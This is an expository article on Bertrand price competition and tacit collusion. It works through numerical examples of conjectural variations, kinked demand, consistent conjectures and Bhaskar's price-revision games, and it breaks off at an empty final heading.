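# Tacit Collusion in Bertrand Price Competition: How Expected Responses to a Price Cut Change the Equilibrium

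## Price competition when each firm takes its rivals' prices as given

Bertrand competition is an economic model in which firms compete by setting prices. All the firms set their prices simultaneously, and buyers then decide how much to buy from each. In the simplest version, the firms sell identical goods at the same constant cost per unit, and two firms are enough to push the price down to that cost, so neither makes a profit. The model is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who sketched its argument about undercutting in 1883.

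The result depends on how a firm expects its rivals to respond when it cuts its price. In the model, it expects their prices to stay the same, so a small cut wins many customers. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to respond. They might match the lower price or punish the cut. Punishment here means any response that lowers the price-cutter's profit, and it can be harsher than matching. If every firm expects such a response, prices may stay well above cost without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Whether they do depends on why firms expect a response and whether rivals would actually carry it out.

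### Identical goods

Suppose two firms sell the same good and each unit costs 20 to make. If the lowest price on offer is p, buyers want 100 − p units in total, and they all buy from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, each firm sells half the total. Either firm could supply the whole market. The game is one-shot, meaning that the firms set prices once and cannot react afterwards.

A single seller charging p would earn a profit of (p − 20)(100 − p). Its profit is highest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units at a margin of 40 and earns 1,600. If two firms both charge 60, they earn 800 each, the most they can earn together. If one firm cuts its price to 59 while the other stays at 60, every buyer switches to the cheaper firm, which sells 41 units at a margin of 39 and earns 1,599. The firms' combined profit falls by only 1, but the firm that cut its price nearly doubles its own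 profit, and the other earns nothing.

So a shared price of 60 is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory: a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The only such equilibrium in pure strategies (each firm picks a definite price and does not randomise) has both firms charging 20. To see that 20 works, note that both firms earn nothing there. A firm that raises its price loses its customers and still earns nothing, and one that drops to 19 sells 81 units at a loss of 1 each. Neither can gain. Every other pair of prices fails:

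- If the lowest price is below 20, a firm charging it loses money on every sale and would do better at 20, where it at least breaks even.
- If one firm charges 20 and the other charges more, the cheap firm is giving its goods away for no profit. Against a rival at 30 it could go up to 29, keep all the buyers and earn 639.
- If both charge more than 20 but different amounts, the dearer firm sells nothing. With prices of 40 and 50, the firm at 50 could move to 39 and earn 1,159.
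- If both charge the same price above 20, each has half the market, and a small enough cut takes all of it at almost the same margin. This is the case of 60 and 59, and it works just as well near the bottom: at 21 each firm earns 39.50, and a cut to 20.90 brings 71.19.

(At 100 or more nobody buys, so if both prices are that high either firm gains by moving to 60.)

The equilibrium is weak, since a firm charging 20 loses nothing by charging more. It also depends slightly on firms being able to set any price. If prices must be whole units, both firms charging 21 is also an equilibrium, because a firm that cut to 20 would lose its profit of 39.50. Both charging 22 is not an equilibrium, because each firm earns 78 at that price and could earn 79 by cutting to 21.

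The gain from undercutting grows with the number of firms. Five firms sharing the monopoly profit get 320 each, and any one of them can earn 1,599 by cutting its price to 59. But two firms are enough to bring the equilibrium price down to cost, so adding more doesn't lower it further. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because few markets with two sellers have prices that low. Prices can stay above cost if firms have limited capacity or compete repeatedly. Some versions of the one-shot game also have high-price equilibria, even when each firm takes its rivals' prices as given.

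### Goods that differ

With identical goods a firm goes from half the market to all of it on the strength of one penny. Most products are not like that, and a second example removes the jump. Two firms have no costs, and firm i sells

q_i = 12 − 2p_i + p_j

units, where p_i is its own price and p_j its rival's. Raising its own price by 1 loses it two units, and a rise of 1 in the rival's price sends it one. (In general form the demand is a − b·p_i + d·p_j, here with a = 12, b = 2 and d = 1.)

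Firm i earns p_i(12 − 2p_i + p_j). Holding p_j fixed, profit peaks where its derivative with respect to p_i is zero, that is where 12 − 4p_i + p_j = 0. This gives the best-response line

p_i = 3 + p_j/4.

A firm's best price is 3 if its rival charges nothing, and it rises by a quarter of a unit for each unit the rival charges. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm charges its best price given the other's. Since the firms are alike, both charge the same price p, where p = 3 + p/4, so p = 4. Each firm then sells 8 units and earns 32.

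If the two firms instead chose a common price p to maximize their joint profit, each would sell 12 − p units and earn p(12 − p), which peaks at 36 when the price is 6. Here too, the more profitable outcome is not an equilibrium. A firm's best response to a rival's price of 6 is 4.5. The firm that cuts its price to 4.5 sells 9 units and earns 40.5, while its rival's profit falls from 36 to 27.

A firm's best-response line gives its best price against each price that its rival might be charging. It does not predict what the rival will do next. In a one-shot game no firm moves along the line, because the rival has already chosen its price or is choosing it at that moment.

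Both examples depend on the assumption that a firm considering a deviation (charging a price other than the expected one) treats its rival's price as fixed. The last two rows below change only that assumption.

| | Identical goods | Differentiated goods |
|---|---|---|
| Nash price, and profit per firm | 20, profit 0 | 4, profit 32 |
| Joint-profit price, and profit per firm | 60, profit 800 | 6, profit 36 |
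| Cut considered | 60 to 59 | 6 to 4.5 |
| Profit from the cut if the rival stays put | 1,599 | 40.5 |
| Profit from the cut if the rival matches it at once | 799.5 | 33.75 |

A firm that expects immediate matching would lose by either cut. Nothing about demand, cost or the number of firms has changed.

### Where the assumption came from

The assumption that each firm takes its rival's choice as given predates the Bertrand model. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, Cournot (1838) imagined two owners of identical springs who supply the same market, each choosing his best output given what the other is selling. The resulting price lies between the monopoly price and cost, and would be about 46.7 in the identical-goods example.

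Cournot asked why the owners would not simply stay at the monopoly price. He answered that one owner can change his output for "a temporary benefit" without foreseeing the other's response. That owner is soon "punished for his mistake", because the other adjusts too, and their successive adjustments move both further from the monopoly outcome. Cournot concluded that they could maintain that outcome only through "a formal engagement", since people are not free from "error and lack of forethought".

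Bertrand (1883), in *Comptes rendus et analyses*, reviewed Cournot's book forty-five years after it appeared. He objected that whatever common price the owners adopt, one of them can cut his price alone, attract all the buyers and double his revenue, "if his rival lets him do so". He concluded that the price would fall without limit and that the problem had no solution, not that price would equal cost. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, argues that Bertrand never proposed the assumption that rivals' prices are fixed, and that he had misread Cournot and thought the owners would combine.

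*Cournot and Mathematical Economics* (Fisher, 1898) contains both the assumption and the competitive result. Irving Fisher thought it more natural to assume that each seller takes the other's price as fixed, rather than the other's output, and saw that each would then undersell the other as long as any profit remained. But he rejected the assumption, writing that no businessman believes it, any more than a chess player believes that his opponent will not interfere with his plans. The businessman's "whole thought is to forecast" the rival's reply, and he may avoid a price cut so as not to start a rate war. According to Magnan de Bornier, Edward Chamberlin and Harold Hotelling, both writing in 1929, did most to attach Bertrand's name to the assumption.

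The best-known objection to assuming that each firm takes its rivals' prices as given comes from the Harvard economist Chamberlin (1929). In *Duopoly*, he distinguished a seller's direct influence on price, which is the effect of his own move if his rivals don't react, from his total influence, which includes the effect of their reactions. When there are few sellers, a price cut by one noticeably reduces the others' sales, so an intelligent seller will expect them to respond. He will see that his cut would lead to a lower price for everyone, including himself, and he will not make it. If all sellers reason this way, they independently arrive at the monopoly price.

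*E H Chamberlin*, an essay on his theory of oligopoly (a market with few sellers), explains that his later work put the point in terms of two demand curves. One shows what a firm would sell at each price if its competitors kept their prices unchanged, and the other shows what it would sell if they always charged the same price as it did. In the differentiated-goods example, starting from a price of 6, the first curve is 18 − 2p and the second is 12 − p. A cut to 4.5 raises sales from 6 to 9 on the first curve but only to 7.5 on the second. The dispute is over which curve a firm should use. Chamberlin did not think it was always the second. He held that the outcome becomes indeterminate once sellers are unsure how far-sighted their rivals are, how many customers a cut would win, or how long rivals would take to respond.

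He insisted, though, that sellers who foresee each other's replies are not colluding. In 1957 he used chess again to make the point, writing that a player who avoids a move because the reply would hurt him has not entered into "a conspiracy in restraint of chess".

Later writers did not follow his use of the word. *Oligopoly, Mutual Dependence and Tacit Collusion* (Chirat and Guicherd, 2021) traces the theory of tacit collusion to this idea of sellers who recognise that they depend on one another. Firms collude when expected responses to deviation keep prices above the Nash price. The collusion is explicit if they have communicated or agreed, and tacit if they have done neither. Antitrust law puts great weight on this difference, although Awaya and Krishna point out that communication does not raise a cartel's profits in most models of repeated competition. Prices above the Nash price that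 do not depend on any expected response are supra-competitive but not collusive.

### What "rivals will respond" can mean

Chamberlin's objection is persuasive for two petrol stations on the same road, whose owners can read each other's signs. But it does not account for the timing of the one-shot Bertrand game. Chess players can respond to each other because they take turns and both see the board. In the Bertrand game, a rival has already set its price when it learns of a cut, and foresight cannot give it another move. The claim that rivals will respond therefore needs a more definite meaning, and there are at least three candidates.

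A firm's expectation that its rival will match a price cut may be a belief about a choice the rival is making at the same time. A firm choosing between 59 and 60 might assume that its rival is in the same position and reasons the same way, so that if it settles on 59, the rival will too. It then expects a profit of 799.5 from the cut instead of 1,599. The rival hasn't seen the cut and so can't be reacting to it. The firm is treating its own decision as a guide to its rival's, which the definition of Nash equilibrium excludes because it holds the other players' choices fixed while one player considers a change. This kind of belief therefore needs a separate defence.

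If the rival can see the cut and then change its price, the game is a different one, with a second move, and timing matters. In the differentiated-goods example, suppose both firms charge 6, one cuts to 4.5, and the other can reprice before anyone has bought. The rival's best reply is 4.125, slightly below the cut, and the first firm's profit falls from 36 to about 32.1. If buyers purchase before the rival replies, the first firm earns 40.5 in the meantime, and the cut is worthwhile only if this temporary gain exceeds its later losses. In either case, the rival chooses the reply that is best for it after the cut, so a firm has no reason to fear a response that its rival would not then want to carry out.

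A commitment made in advance removes that restriction. Before prices are set, the rival binds itself to a rule, for example through a binding promise to match prices or a pricing program that it cannot override in time. Suppose the rule is to drop its price to zero if the other firm goes below 6. The other firm would then earn 13.5 if it cut to 4.5. Without a commitment, this threat would be hard to believe, because after such a cut the rival would earn nothing at a price of zero but about 34 at 4.125. If the rival cannot escape the rule, the cut is a mistake, and the rule costs the rival nothing as long as the other firm stays at 6. But the rule can prevent the cut only if the other firm knows about it before setting its price.

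## Beliefs about how a rival's price moves with one's own

Economists first brought expected responses into the theory by changing what each firm believes in a one-shot game, without adding a second move or a commitment. Arthur Bowley, an English statistician, took this step in his *Mathematical Groundwork of Economics* (1924). Cournot's spring owner takes the other owner's output as given, whereas a producer in Bowley's model expects the other's output to change by some amount when he changes his own. Economists call this expected change a conjectural variation, or a conjecture for short.

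A firm's conjecture about prices is a number v, the amount by which it believes its rival's price moves when its own price moves by one unit. In the Bertrand model, v = 0. A firm with v = 1 believes its rival will match any price change exactly, and a firm with v = 0.5 believes its rival will match half of it.

### From the belief to the price

In the differentiated-goods example, firm i earns p_i(a − b·p_i + d·p_j). If it raises its price a little, it earns more on each unit it still sells but loses sales at a rate of b units per unit of price. With a conjecture, it also expects the rival's price to go up by v for each unit, which would send d·v of those sales back. Its profit peaks where

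a − 2b·p_i + d·p_j + d·v·p_i = 0.

Without the last term, this is the condition that gave the best-response line in the Bertrand model. If both firms hold the same conjecture, they charge the same price p, so a = p(2b − d − d·v) and

p = a/(2b − d − d·v).

With a = 12, b = 2 and d = 1, the price is 12/(3 − v). If neither firm expects a response (v = 0), the price is 4, the Nash price. If each expects exact matching (v = 1), it is 6, the joint-profit price, because each firm in effect chooses one price for both. Halfway matching (v = 0.5) gives 4.8, which is less than halfway from 4 to 6, but each firm already earns 34.56, compared with 36 at the joint-profit price. If each firm expects its rival to move by the same amount in the opposite direction (v = −1), the price is 3, below the Nash price.

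Partial matching does not raise the equilibrium price when firms sell identical goods. Suppose both charge 60 and each believes that the other would follow 90 percent of any cut (v = 0.9). A firm that cuts its price to 59 then expects its rival to charge 59.10, so it expects to win every buyer and earn a profit of 1,599. The same reasoning holds for any v below 1 and any price above cost, so the equilibrium price stays at 20, as in the Bertrand model, until v reaches 1, where it jumps to 60.

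Bowley and most of his successors worked with outputs, where the effect is smoother. In the identical-goods example, suppose each firm chooses its output and believes that the other's output will change by some fraction of any change in its own. If the fraction is 0, the price is the Cournot price of 46.7. If it is 1, both firms restrict output together and the price is 60. If it is −1, each firm believes that the other will exactly offset any change in its output and leave the price unchanged, so the price is the competitive one of 20.

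Conjectures have become popular in empirical work because one number can represent everything from competition to monopoly. *The evolution of consistent conjectures* (Dixon and Somma, 2003) cites the economist Stephen Martin's view that such models have guided empirical research better than game theory has. An economist who knows the demand curve and the costs can calculate v from the price. In the example, v = 3 − 12/p, so a price of 5 implies a v of 0.6. But this does not show that either manager expects the other to follow 60 percent of a price change, because anything else that held the price at 5, such as a secret agreement, would give the same number.

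### When firms expect rivals to follow cuts but not rises

So far v has been the same for price cuts and price rises. In 1939 Paul Sweezy in the United States and Robert Hall and Charles Hitch in Oxford independently proposed that it differs between the two. In their account, a firm believes that its rivals will match a price cut to avoid losing customers, but will not follow a price rise, because they gain the customers it loses. The conjecture v is therefore 1 for cuts and 0 for rises.

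Suppose a firm expects its rival to match a price cut but not a price increase. In Chamberlin's terms, it expects to move along the demand curve that holds the rival's price fixed if it raises its price, and along the curve on which the two prices move together if it cuts. The first curve is flatter, meaning that a given price change affects sales more, so the firm's expected demand has a kink at its current price.

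Suppose both firms in the differentiated-goods example charge 5 and earn 35 each. If one raises its price to 5.50 and the other stays at 5, it sells 6 units and earns 33. If it cuts to 4.50 and the other matches, it sells 7.5 units and earns 33.75. Both changes look bad, so it stays where it is. The same reasoning works over a whole range of prices:

- A lone rise from a common price p does not pay if 12 − 3p ≤ 0, that is if p is at least 4.
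- A matched cut does not pay if 12 − 2p ≥ 0, that is if p is at most 6.

Every price from 4 to 6 is therefore an equilibrium, in the sense that neither firm wants to change its price given what it believes. Only 4 is also a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. At 5, for example, a firm would earn more by cutting its price if its rival kept charging 5.

The range of equilibrium prices is wider when the goods are identical. At a common price of 40, each firm earns 600. A firm that cut its price to 39 would earn 579.50 if its rival matched the cut, and one that raised its price to 41 would earn nothing if its rival didn't follow. Firms likewise lose by changing their price from any other starting point between 20 and 60. At 20, a firm earns nothing whether it keeps its price or raises it. Above 60, a firm gains from a cut even if its rival matches it, so the range stops at 60, the monopoly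 price. Currarini and Marini, in *The Kinked Demand Model and the Stability of Cooperation*, show more generally that matching price cuts but not price rises sustains monopoly pricing if the firms are alike and some regularity conditions hold.

The belief does not determine where in the range the price will be, because it describes only departures from an existing price. A firm charging 4.30 and a firm charging 5.70 can hold the same belief, and neither will change its price. Hall and Hitch explained the price itself by what businessmen told them in interviews, which was that they added a customary profit margin to their full average cost, including overheads. On this account, the kink explains only why the price stays where custom has set it. *The Kinked Demand Curve with a Conjectural Hitch* (Bradfield, 2007) defends the theory but quotes the economist Rothschild's 1992 verdict that the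 location of the kink is "indeterminate and hence unpredictable".

The theory also has a logical problem. As Bhaskar (2007) points out in *The Kinked Demand Curve*, it assumes that a firm cares only about its profit after its rivals have adjusted, since otherwise the firm would also consider what it gains from a price cut before they match it. A firm at 5 could then try 6 at no cost, because it could go back if its rival stayed at 5. The rival can foresee this and would compare profits of 35 each at the old price with 36 each at the new one, so it ought to follow. If the time it takes to adjust doesn't matter, then the belief that rivals ignore price rises is hard to maintain at any price below 6.

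### Stigler's evidence against the kink

The kink became famous as an explanation of why prices in concentrated industries seemed to change rarely. With a kink, small changes in cost don't change the price. In the example, if both firms charge 5 and the unit cost rises from 0 to 1, neither firm gains by raising its price alone. A firm that expects its rival to stay at 5 wants to charge more only if the unit cost exceeds 1.50.

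In *The Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve and Rigid Prices*, Stigler (1947) tested the theory that firms expect rivals to follow price cuts but not rises. *Note on the Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve* (Smith, 1948) describes the two kinds of evidence he used. Stigler examined the price histories of firms in several industries to see whether businessmen had reason to expect this behavior. He also counted price changes. A monopolist has no rivals and therefore no kink in its demand curve, so if the kink makes prices rigid, a monopolist's prices should change more often than those of firms in an oligopoly.

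Stigler found the opposite, that prices changed less often when a good had one supplier than when it had a few. *The Relative Rigidity of Monopoly Pricing* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) reports his figures for June 1929 to May 1937, a period that includes the Depression. Of the two goods with a single supplier, nickel never changed in price and aluminium changed twice. Of the 19 goods with a few suppliers each, only sulphur had fewer than four price changes, and half had more than ten. According to Bhaskar, the price histories also did not show the predicted asymmetry.

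Later studies mostly agreed with him. Walter Primeaux and Mark Bomball compared 17 American electricity duopolies with 22 monopolies between 1959 and 1970. This comparison is cleaner because electricity is the same whoever sells it and utilities could not legally depart from their listed prices. Each duopolist changed its price more often than a monopolist did, and two or three times as often for small users. A study of 88 drugs found no clear difference.

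This is strong evidence against the idea that the kink makes oligopoly prices unusually rigid, but weaker evidence that firms don't hold the belief. Monopolists may have other reasons for leaving prices alone. Rotemberg and Saloner show that if changing a price has a small fixed cost, a duopolist can gain more from changing it than a monopolist, because a duopolist with an outdated price loses customers to its rival or ends up serving unprofitable ones. They also note that a kink allows many equilibria, so firms may move to another one when costs change.

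Bradfield thinks Stigler tested a claim that was never central to the theory. Sweezy mentioned rigid prices only at the end of his article, as a subject for another occasion, and both 1939 papers allowed for prices that jump. In Bradfield's own version, firms in a recession come to believe that their rivals would welcome a price rise and follow it, so the kink moves up and prices rise while demand is falling. This may well happen, but if the belief can change whenever conditions do, it is hard to think of a price history that would count against the theory.

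In a study published in 1991, Bhaskar, Stephen Machin and Gavin Reid asked firms how they expected rivals to respond to price rises and cuts. The firms expected different responses to the two, as the theory describes. Their answers suggest that some managers think this way, but don't show that rivals would respond as expected.

### Requiring the conjecture to be correct

If v can take any value, the theory allows almost any price. One way to narrow the range is to require firms' beliefs about each other's responses to be correct. Wassily Leontief had this idea in 1936, but according to Giocoli (2005), in *The escape from conjectural variations*, most economists of the time refused to use it, partly because it required too much forecasting ability from firms. Timothy Bresnahan revived it in 1981. He called a conjecture consistent if it equals the true slope of the rival's best-response line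 at the equilibrium.

The conjecture in the Bertrand model fails this test, since v is 0 but the best-response line p_i = 3 + p_j/4 has a slope of 1/4. Replacing 0 with 1/4 does not quite repair it, because a firm's conjecture affects its own best response. Solving the first-order condition for p_i gives

p_i = (a + d·p_j)/(2b − d·v),

a line with slope d/(2b − d·v). If both firms believe in a v of 1/4, the slope becomes 1/3.75, or about 0.267. If they believe in that, it becomes 0.268, and there it settles. A consistent conjecture is one that reproduces itself, so that v = d/(2b − d·v), or

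d·v² − 2b·v + d = 0.

For the example, this is v² − 4v + 1 = 0, with solutions 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27 and 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73. The larger solution is ruled out because when v is above 2, the first-order condition gives the price at which a firm expects the lowest profit. With v ≈ 0.27, the price is 12/(3 − 0.27), or about 4.39, and each firm earns 33.4.

Beliefs that are correct in Bresnahan's sense raise the price above 4, but only by a fifth of the distance to 6. A belief in full matching (v = 1) is not correct in this sense, because a firm that holds it has a best-response line with a slope of 1/3. The firm would want to match only a third of its rival's price change while expecting the rival to match all of its own.

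Bresnahan studied firms that choose outputs. Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural variations and evolutionary stability*, worked out the case of prices, and their formula gives the same 0.27 for the example. If the two goods are more alike, with d at 99 percent of b, the consistent v is 0.87, close to full matching. The price is still only about 13 percent of the joint-profit price, because customers switch so readily that even a slight undercut is profitable. When firms choose outputs, the consistent conjecture is instead negative, which makes them more competitive than Cournot's firms. With identical goods and a constant unit cost, it is −1, which brings the price down to cost.

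Whether the answer is unique depends on how consistent conjectures are defined. Bresnahan proposed a more general definition in 1983, and *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every possible outcome satisfies it.

### The objection that nobody can react

The game is one-shot. A firm with v = 0.27 that considers raising its price from 4.39 to 5.39 expects its rival to raise its own price by 0.27 in response. But the rival has no later move, so the response the firm expects cannot occur in the game.

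The belief also lowers the firm's profit. If the rival's price is 4.39, a firm that took it as fixed would charge 4.10 and earn 33.6, slightly more than the 33.4 it earns by charging 4.39. A firm that believes in full matching loses more, since it earns 36 at a price of 6 when it could earn 40.5 by cutting to 4.50. Neither firm would ordinarily discover its mistake, because a firm that never cuts its price never learns that its rival would have kept its own price unchanged. A false belief of this kind could therefore last a long time, but that gives a rational firm no reason to adopt it.

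Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, argues that rational conjectures work only with the help of an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not maximize anything, and concludes that they are unsuitable for studying competition among firms that do. In the example, the rival's price has to rise by 0.27, but a rival pursuing its own profit in the one-shot game would not raise it by that much. Thomas Lindh's *The Inconsistency Of Consistent Conjectures* (1992) makes the same kind of criticism.

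Makowski's objection applies even to a consistent conjecture. Such a conjecture equals the actual slope of the rival's best-response line, but no firm moves along that line in a one-shot game. Giving the rival a real second move does not solve the problem. A rival that sees the first price and then sets its own final price has no further reaction to predict, so it follows the ordinary best-response line, with a slope of 0.25. The value of 0.27 is correct only for a rival that expects a further reaction, and none occurs.

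Andrew Daughety complained in 1985 that no model with a conjectural variation "explains how it is formed or whence it came". Anyone defending such a model has to supply that explanation, and there have been two main attempts.

### Conjectures as shorthand for a longer game

Real firms usually compete more than once, and a rival can respond next month to this month's price cut. On this view, v summarizes that longer game. Engelbert Dockner (1992) and Luís Cabral (1995), among others, looked for conditions under which a one-shot model with conjectures gives the same result as a dynamic model without them.

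Müller and Normann describe Cabral's result for a market with linear demand in which firms choose outputs repeatedly and any firm that deviates is punished very harshly. For each discount factor (the value today of one unit of profit in the next period), there is a conjecture that gives the same output as the best equilibrium the firms can sustain, so the conjecture takes the place of the discount factor. In 1999, Michael Pfaffermayr showed something similar for prices. The one-shot model can represent firms that keep to the joint-profit price in a repeated game with differentiated goods.

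This justifies using v as a description. An economist who finds a v of 0.6 can say that the firms behave as if each expected the other to follow 60 percent of a price change, without saying what sustains the price. It does not justify the belief itself, as Müller and Normann point out, because in the repeated game a firm need not think that its rival's price moves by 0.6 for each unit of its own. The firms may instead expect any cut to start a price war. Using v for predictions is also risky, because if a merger or a new competitor changes what the firms could gain by deviating, v may change too, by an amount that can only be worked out from the repeated game.

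### Conjectures that survive because they pay

The other defence relies on selection rather than reasoning. Dixon and Somma imagine a large population of firms that meet in pairs, each with a fixed conjecture. More profitable conjectures become more common because other firms imitate them, managers take them to other firms, or less successful firms go bankrupt. In their model, where firms choose outputs and unit costs rise with output, only conjectures close to the consistent one survive in the long run. They argue that Makowski's and Lindh's criticisms don't apply, since no firm has to work out that its conjecture is right.

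Müller and Normann reach the same conclusion for prices. Only the consistent conjecture is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once every firm holds it, a few firms with a different conjecture cannot do better and spread. The differentiated-goods example shows why. Each entry below is a firm's profit, given its own conjecture and its rival's, when both charge the prices at which their best-response lines cross.

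| Own conjecture | Rival has v = 0 | Rival has v = 0.27 | Rival has v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 38.1 |
| v = 0.27 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 38.4 |
| v = 1 | 29.8 | 31.0 | 36.0 |

A firm with v = 0.27 earns more than it would with either of the other two conjectures, whatever its rival believes. Firms as a group would earn the most, 36 each, if they all believed in full matching, but a newcomer with v = 0.27 would earn 38.4 against them and its conjecture would spread. The price therefore moves away from the joint-profit level and ends at 4.39.

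A moderately positive conjecture is profitable because it makes a firm charge more, and a rival that knows this charges more as well. Its accuracy about reactions has little to do with this. Müller and Normann compare the conjecture to a commitment, and so assume that firms know each other's conjectures whenever they meet. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a firm with v = 0.27 enters a population where every other firm has v = 0, and its rival does not know its conjecture. The rival charges 4 as usual. The newcomer charges 4.29 and earns 31.8, while a firm with v = 0 would have earned 32. When conjectures are hidden, selection therefore favours firms that expect no response.

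Müller and Normann also see a problem in their result for economists who use v to measure how competitive an industry is. If only one conjecture can survive, an estimate of 0.6 cannot reflect a stable conjecture, and something else must be keeping the price up.

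## Rivals who can respond before customers buy

A firm may be right to expect its rival to follow a price cut, because the rival may have time to act before customers buy. A shop that lowers its price in the morning gains nothing if the shop across the street matches it before the first customer arrives. Whether the prospect of such a response keeps prices high depends on how likely the rival is to respond in time and on what it does.

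### How likely the response has to be

Suppose n firms sell identical goods at the same price, between cost and the monopoly price, and split a total profit of Π equally, so each earns Π/n. If one firm cuts its price slightly, there is a probability m that the others respond before anyone buys. Otherwise, the firm serves the whole market and earns almost Π.

If the others respond by matching, the firm still gets its usual share of the market at almost the old price. Its expected profit from the cut is therefore

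(1 − m)Π + m·Π/n,

which is more than Π/n for every m below 1. With two firms at 60 and a 95 percent chance of matching, a tiny cut brings about 840 instead of 800. Matching is a weak deterrent because it hardly hurts. A firm that is matched loses next to nothing, so even a small chance of getting away with the cut makes it worth trying.

If the others respond by dropping their price to cost, a firm whose cut they answer in time earns nothing, and its expected profit is (1 − m)Π. The cut does not pay if this is no more than Π/n, that is if

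m ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To deter a price cut, the chance that rivals respond before customers buy must be at least 50 percent with two firms, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. The required chance rises with the number of firms because a firm with a smaller share of the market has less to lose by cutting its price.

Matching deters price cuts somewhat better if firms can't make tiny cuts. Suppose two firms charge 40 and prices must be whole units. Each earns 600 if neither changes its price. A firm that cuts to 39 earns 1,159 if its rival responds too late and 579.50 if the rival matches in time. The cut therefore doesn't raise expected profit if m, the probability of a timely match, is at least about 0.965. If both firms charge 60, the required m is above 0.999, because near the monopoly price a matched cut of one unit costs a firm only 0.50.

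When the goods differ, an imperfect chance of matching raises the price gradually. In the differentiated-goods example, a small cut from a common price p gains a firm 3p − 12 per unit of the cut if the rival stays put, and loses it 12 − 2p if the rival matches. Weighting the two by their probabilities, the cut does not pay as long as

p ≤ 12/(3 − m).

This is the formula for the equilibrium price with a conjecture, but with m in place of v. A 50 percent chance of full matching supports prices up to 4.80. A belief in halfway matching produced the same price, but here the firm's expectation is correct.

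These conditions assume a particular response to a price cut, but a rival might prefer a different one. Suppose one of two firms cuts its price from 60 to 59, and its rival can change its own price just before customers buy. The rival would rather charge 58 and take the whole market than match the cut or drop to cost. Charging 58 would deter the first firm just as well, since that firm would sell nothing. But a rival that can move last has no reason to wait for a cut, because it could undercut a price of 60 in the same way. Firms can therefore sustain a high price only under rules that make a rival want to match a cut but not go below it.

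### Prices that firms can revise before anyone buys

Several economists proposed such rules between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Thomas Marschak and Reinhard Selten (1978) studied firms that judge a deviation by the result after the others have responded. Dale Stahl (1986) let sellers revoke their prices, and Ante Farm and Jörgen Weibull (1987) worked on a similar model of flexible pricing. The economist V. Bhaskar then gave the idea a particularly simple form. In his 1988 game, two firms set prices as follows:

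1. Both announce a price.
2. Each sees the other's price and may lower its own.
3. They repeat the second step until neither wants to go lower. Only then do customers buy.

Suppose both firms have announced a price of 60 and firm A lowers its price to 59. If firm B stays at 60, it sells nothing. If B matches the cut, each firm earns 799.50. If B goes to 58, A will match that, and each will earn 798. B's most profitable response is therefore to match exactly, and it will do so even though neither firm has made a threat. A can foresee this, so it does not cut, because 799.50 is less than the 800 it earns at 60.

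The open-ended rule is essential because if the game had a known final round in which firms could charge anything, each would undercut the other in that round, and their earlier announcements would not matter. Bhaskar calls the Bertrand outcome "irresistible" in that case.

His later summary sets out an even simpler version with two stages, adapted from a 1986 model by Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite. Firms first announce prices, and then each chooses a final price no lower than the lowest announcement. In the second stage they compete as in the Bertrand model, but with the lowest announcement as a price floor. As long as the floor isn't too low, all firms end up charging it.

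Many prices are equilibria of this game. If both firms have a cost of 20 and both announce 40, neither can do better by changing its announcement alone. A firm that announces 50 has to lower its price to 40 anyway, and one that announces 30 brings both prices down to 30. The same is true of any common announcement from 20 to 60. Each firm also behaves sensibly at the second stage, so requiring threats to be credible does not rule out any of these equilibria.

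Bhaskar rules out all but one by excluding weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Compare announcing 40 with announcing 60:

- If the other firm announces 40 or less, its announcement sets the price in both cases, and the choice makes no difference.
- If the other firm announces 50, a firm that announced 40 earns 600 and one that announced 60 earns 750.
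- If the other firm announces 60 or more, the firm that announced 40 again earns 600, and the one that announced 60 earns 800.

So a firm loses nothing by announcing 60. Announcing more would be a mistake, because if the other firm did the same, the price would be higher than the one at which either firm earns the most. Each firm should announce the price it would like everyone to charge, which is the monopoly price when their costs are equal.

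When costs differ, the firm that prefers the lower common price determines that price. Suppose firm A's cost is 20 and firm B's is 30. If they have to charge the same price and share the market, A prefers 60 and B prefers 65. After they announce these prices, B lowers its price to 60 because it would lose all its customers to A at 65. A then earns 800 and B earns 600.

The result holds only if the firms' costs do not differ too much. A could drive B out by charging just under B's cost of 30, but it would earn about 700, less than the 800 it earns by sharing the market. If B's cost were 32, A would earn about 816 by driving B out, so the high price would not last.

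*The kinked demand curve revisited* (Sen, 2004) describes the corresponding result for Bhaskar's 1988 duopoly. In its only subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each firm's plan is its best from every point in the game onwards), both firms charge the lower of their preferred common prices. Firm B's kinked belief is then correct, since A would match a price cut by B but ignore a rise. But prices still respond to costs. If A's cost rises from 20 to 24, its preferred price rises from 60 to 62, and B matches it.

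In Bhaskar's 1989 version, firms can also raise their prices. According to Farm's *Price Formation in Consumer Markets* (2013), announced prices become final only when every firm has repeated its own announcement after seeing the others', so any firm can block the current prices by changing its own. A firm that cuts to 59 while its rival is at 60 therefore can't sell at 59 unless the rival accepts the difference by repeating 60. If both firms prefer the same price, it is a Nash equilibrium for them to start there and copy each other's last announcement.

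Farm draws a general rule from this and credits it to Kenneth Boulding's 1941 work. The market price falls if at least one firm would gain from a lower price even after the others followed, and it rises only if every firm would gain from a higher one. Farm adds that the firm preferring the lowest price can impose it on the others only if it has spare capacity. Otherwise it can't serve all the customers who would leave a rival with a higher price, and the rival may find it profitable to charge more.

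In all these games, m equals 1 because nobody buys until the firms have finished responding. Farm defends this assumption by supposing that firms adjust their prices briefly and then keep them for a quarter or a year. That may be roughly true of firms that publish price lists. But at a petrol station customers arrive all day, and some will buy before a nearby station has noticed a price cut. The earlier calculation shows that a tiny cut is profitable if the goods are identical and even 5 percent of sales happen before rivals match it. Robert Anderson (1988) approached the same idea through repeated competition, with the time between moves shrinking towards zero, so that a firm gains almost nothing before its rivals respond.

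### Promising customers to match

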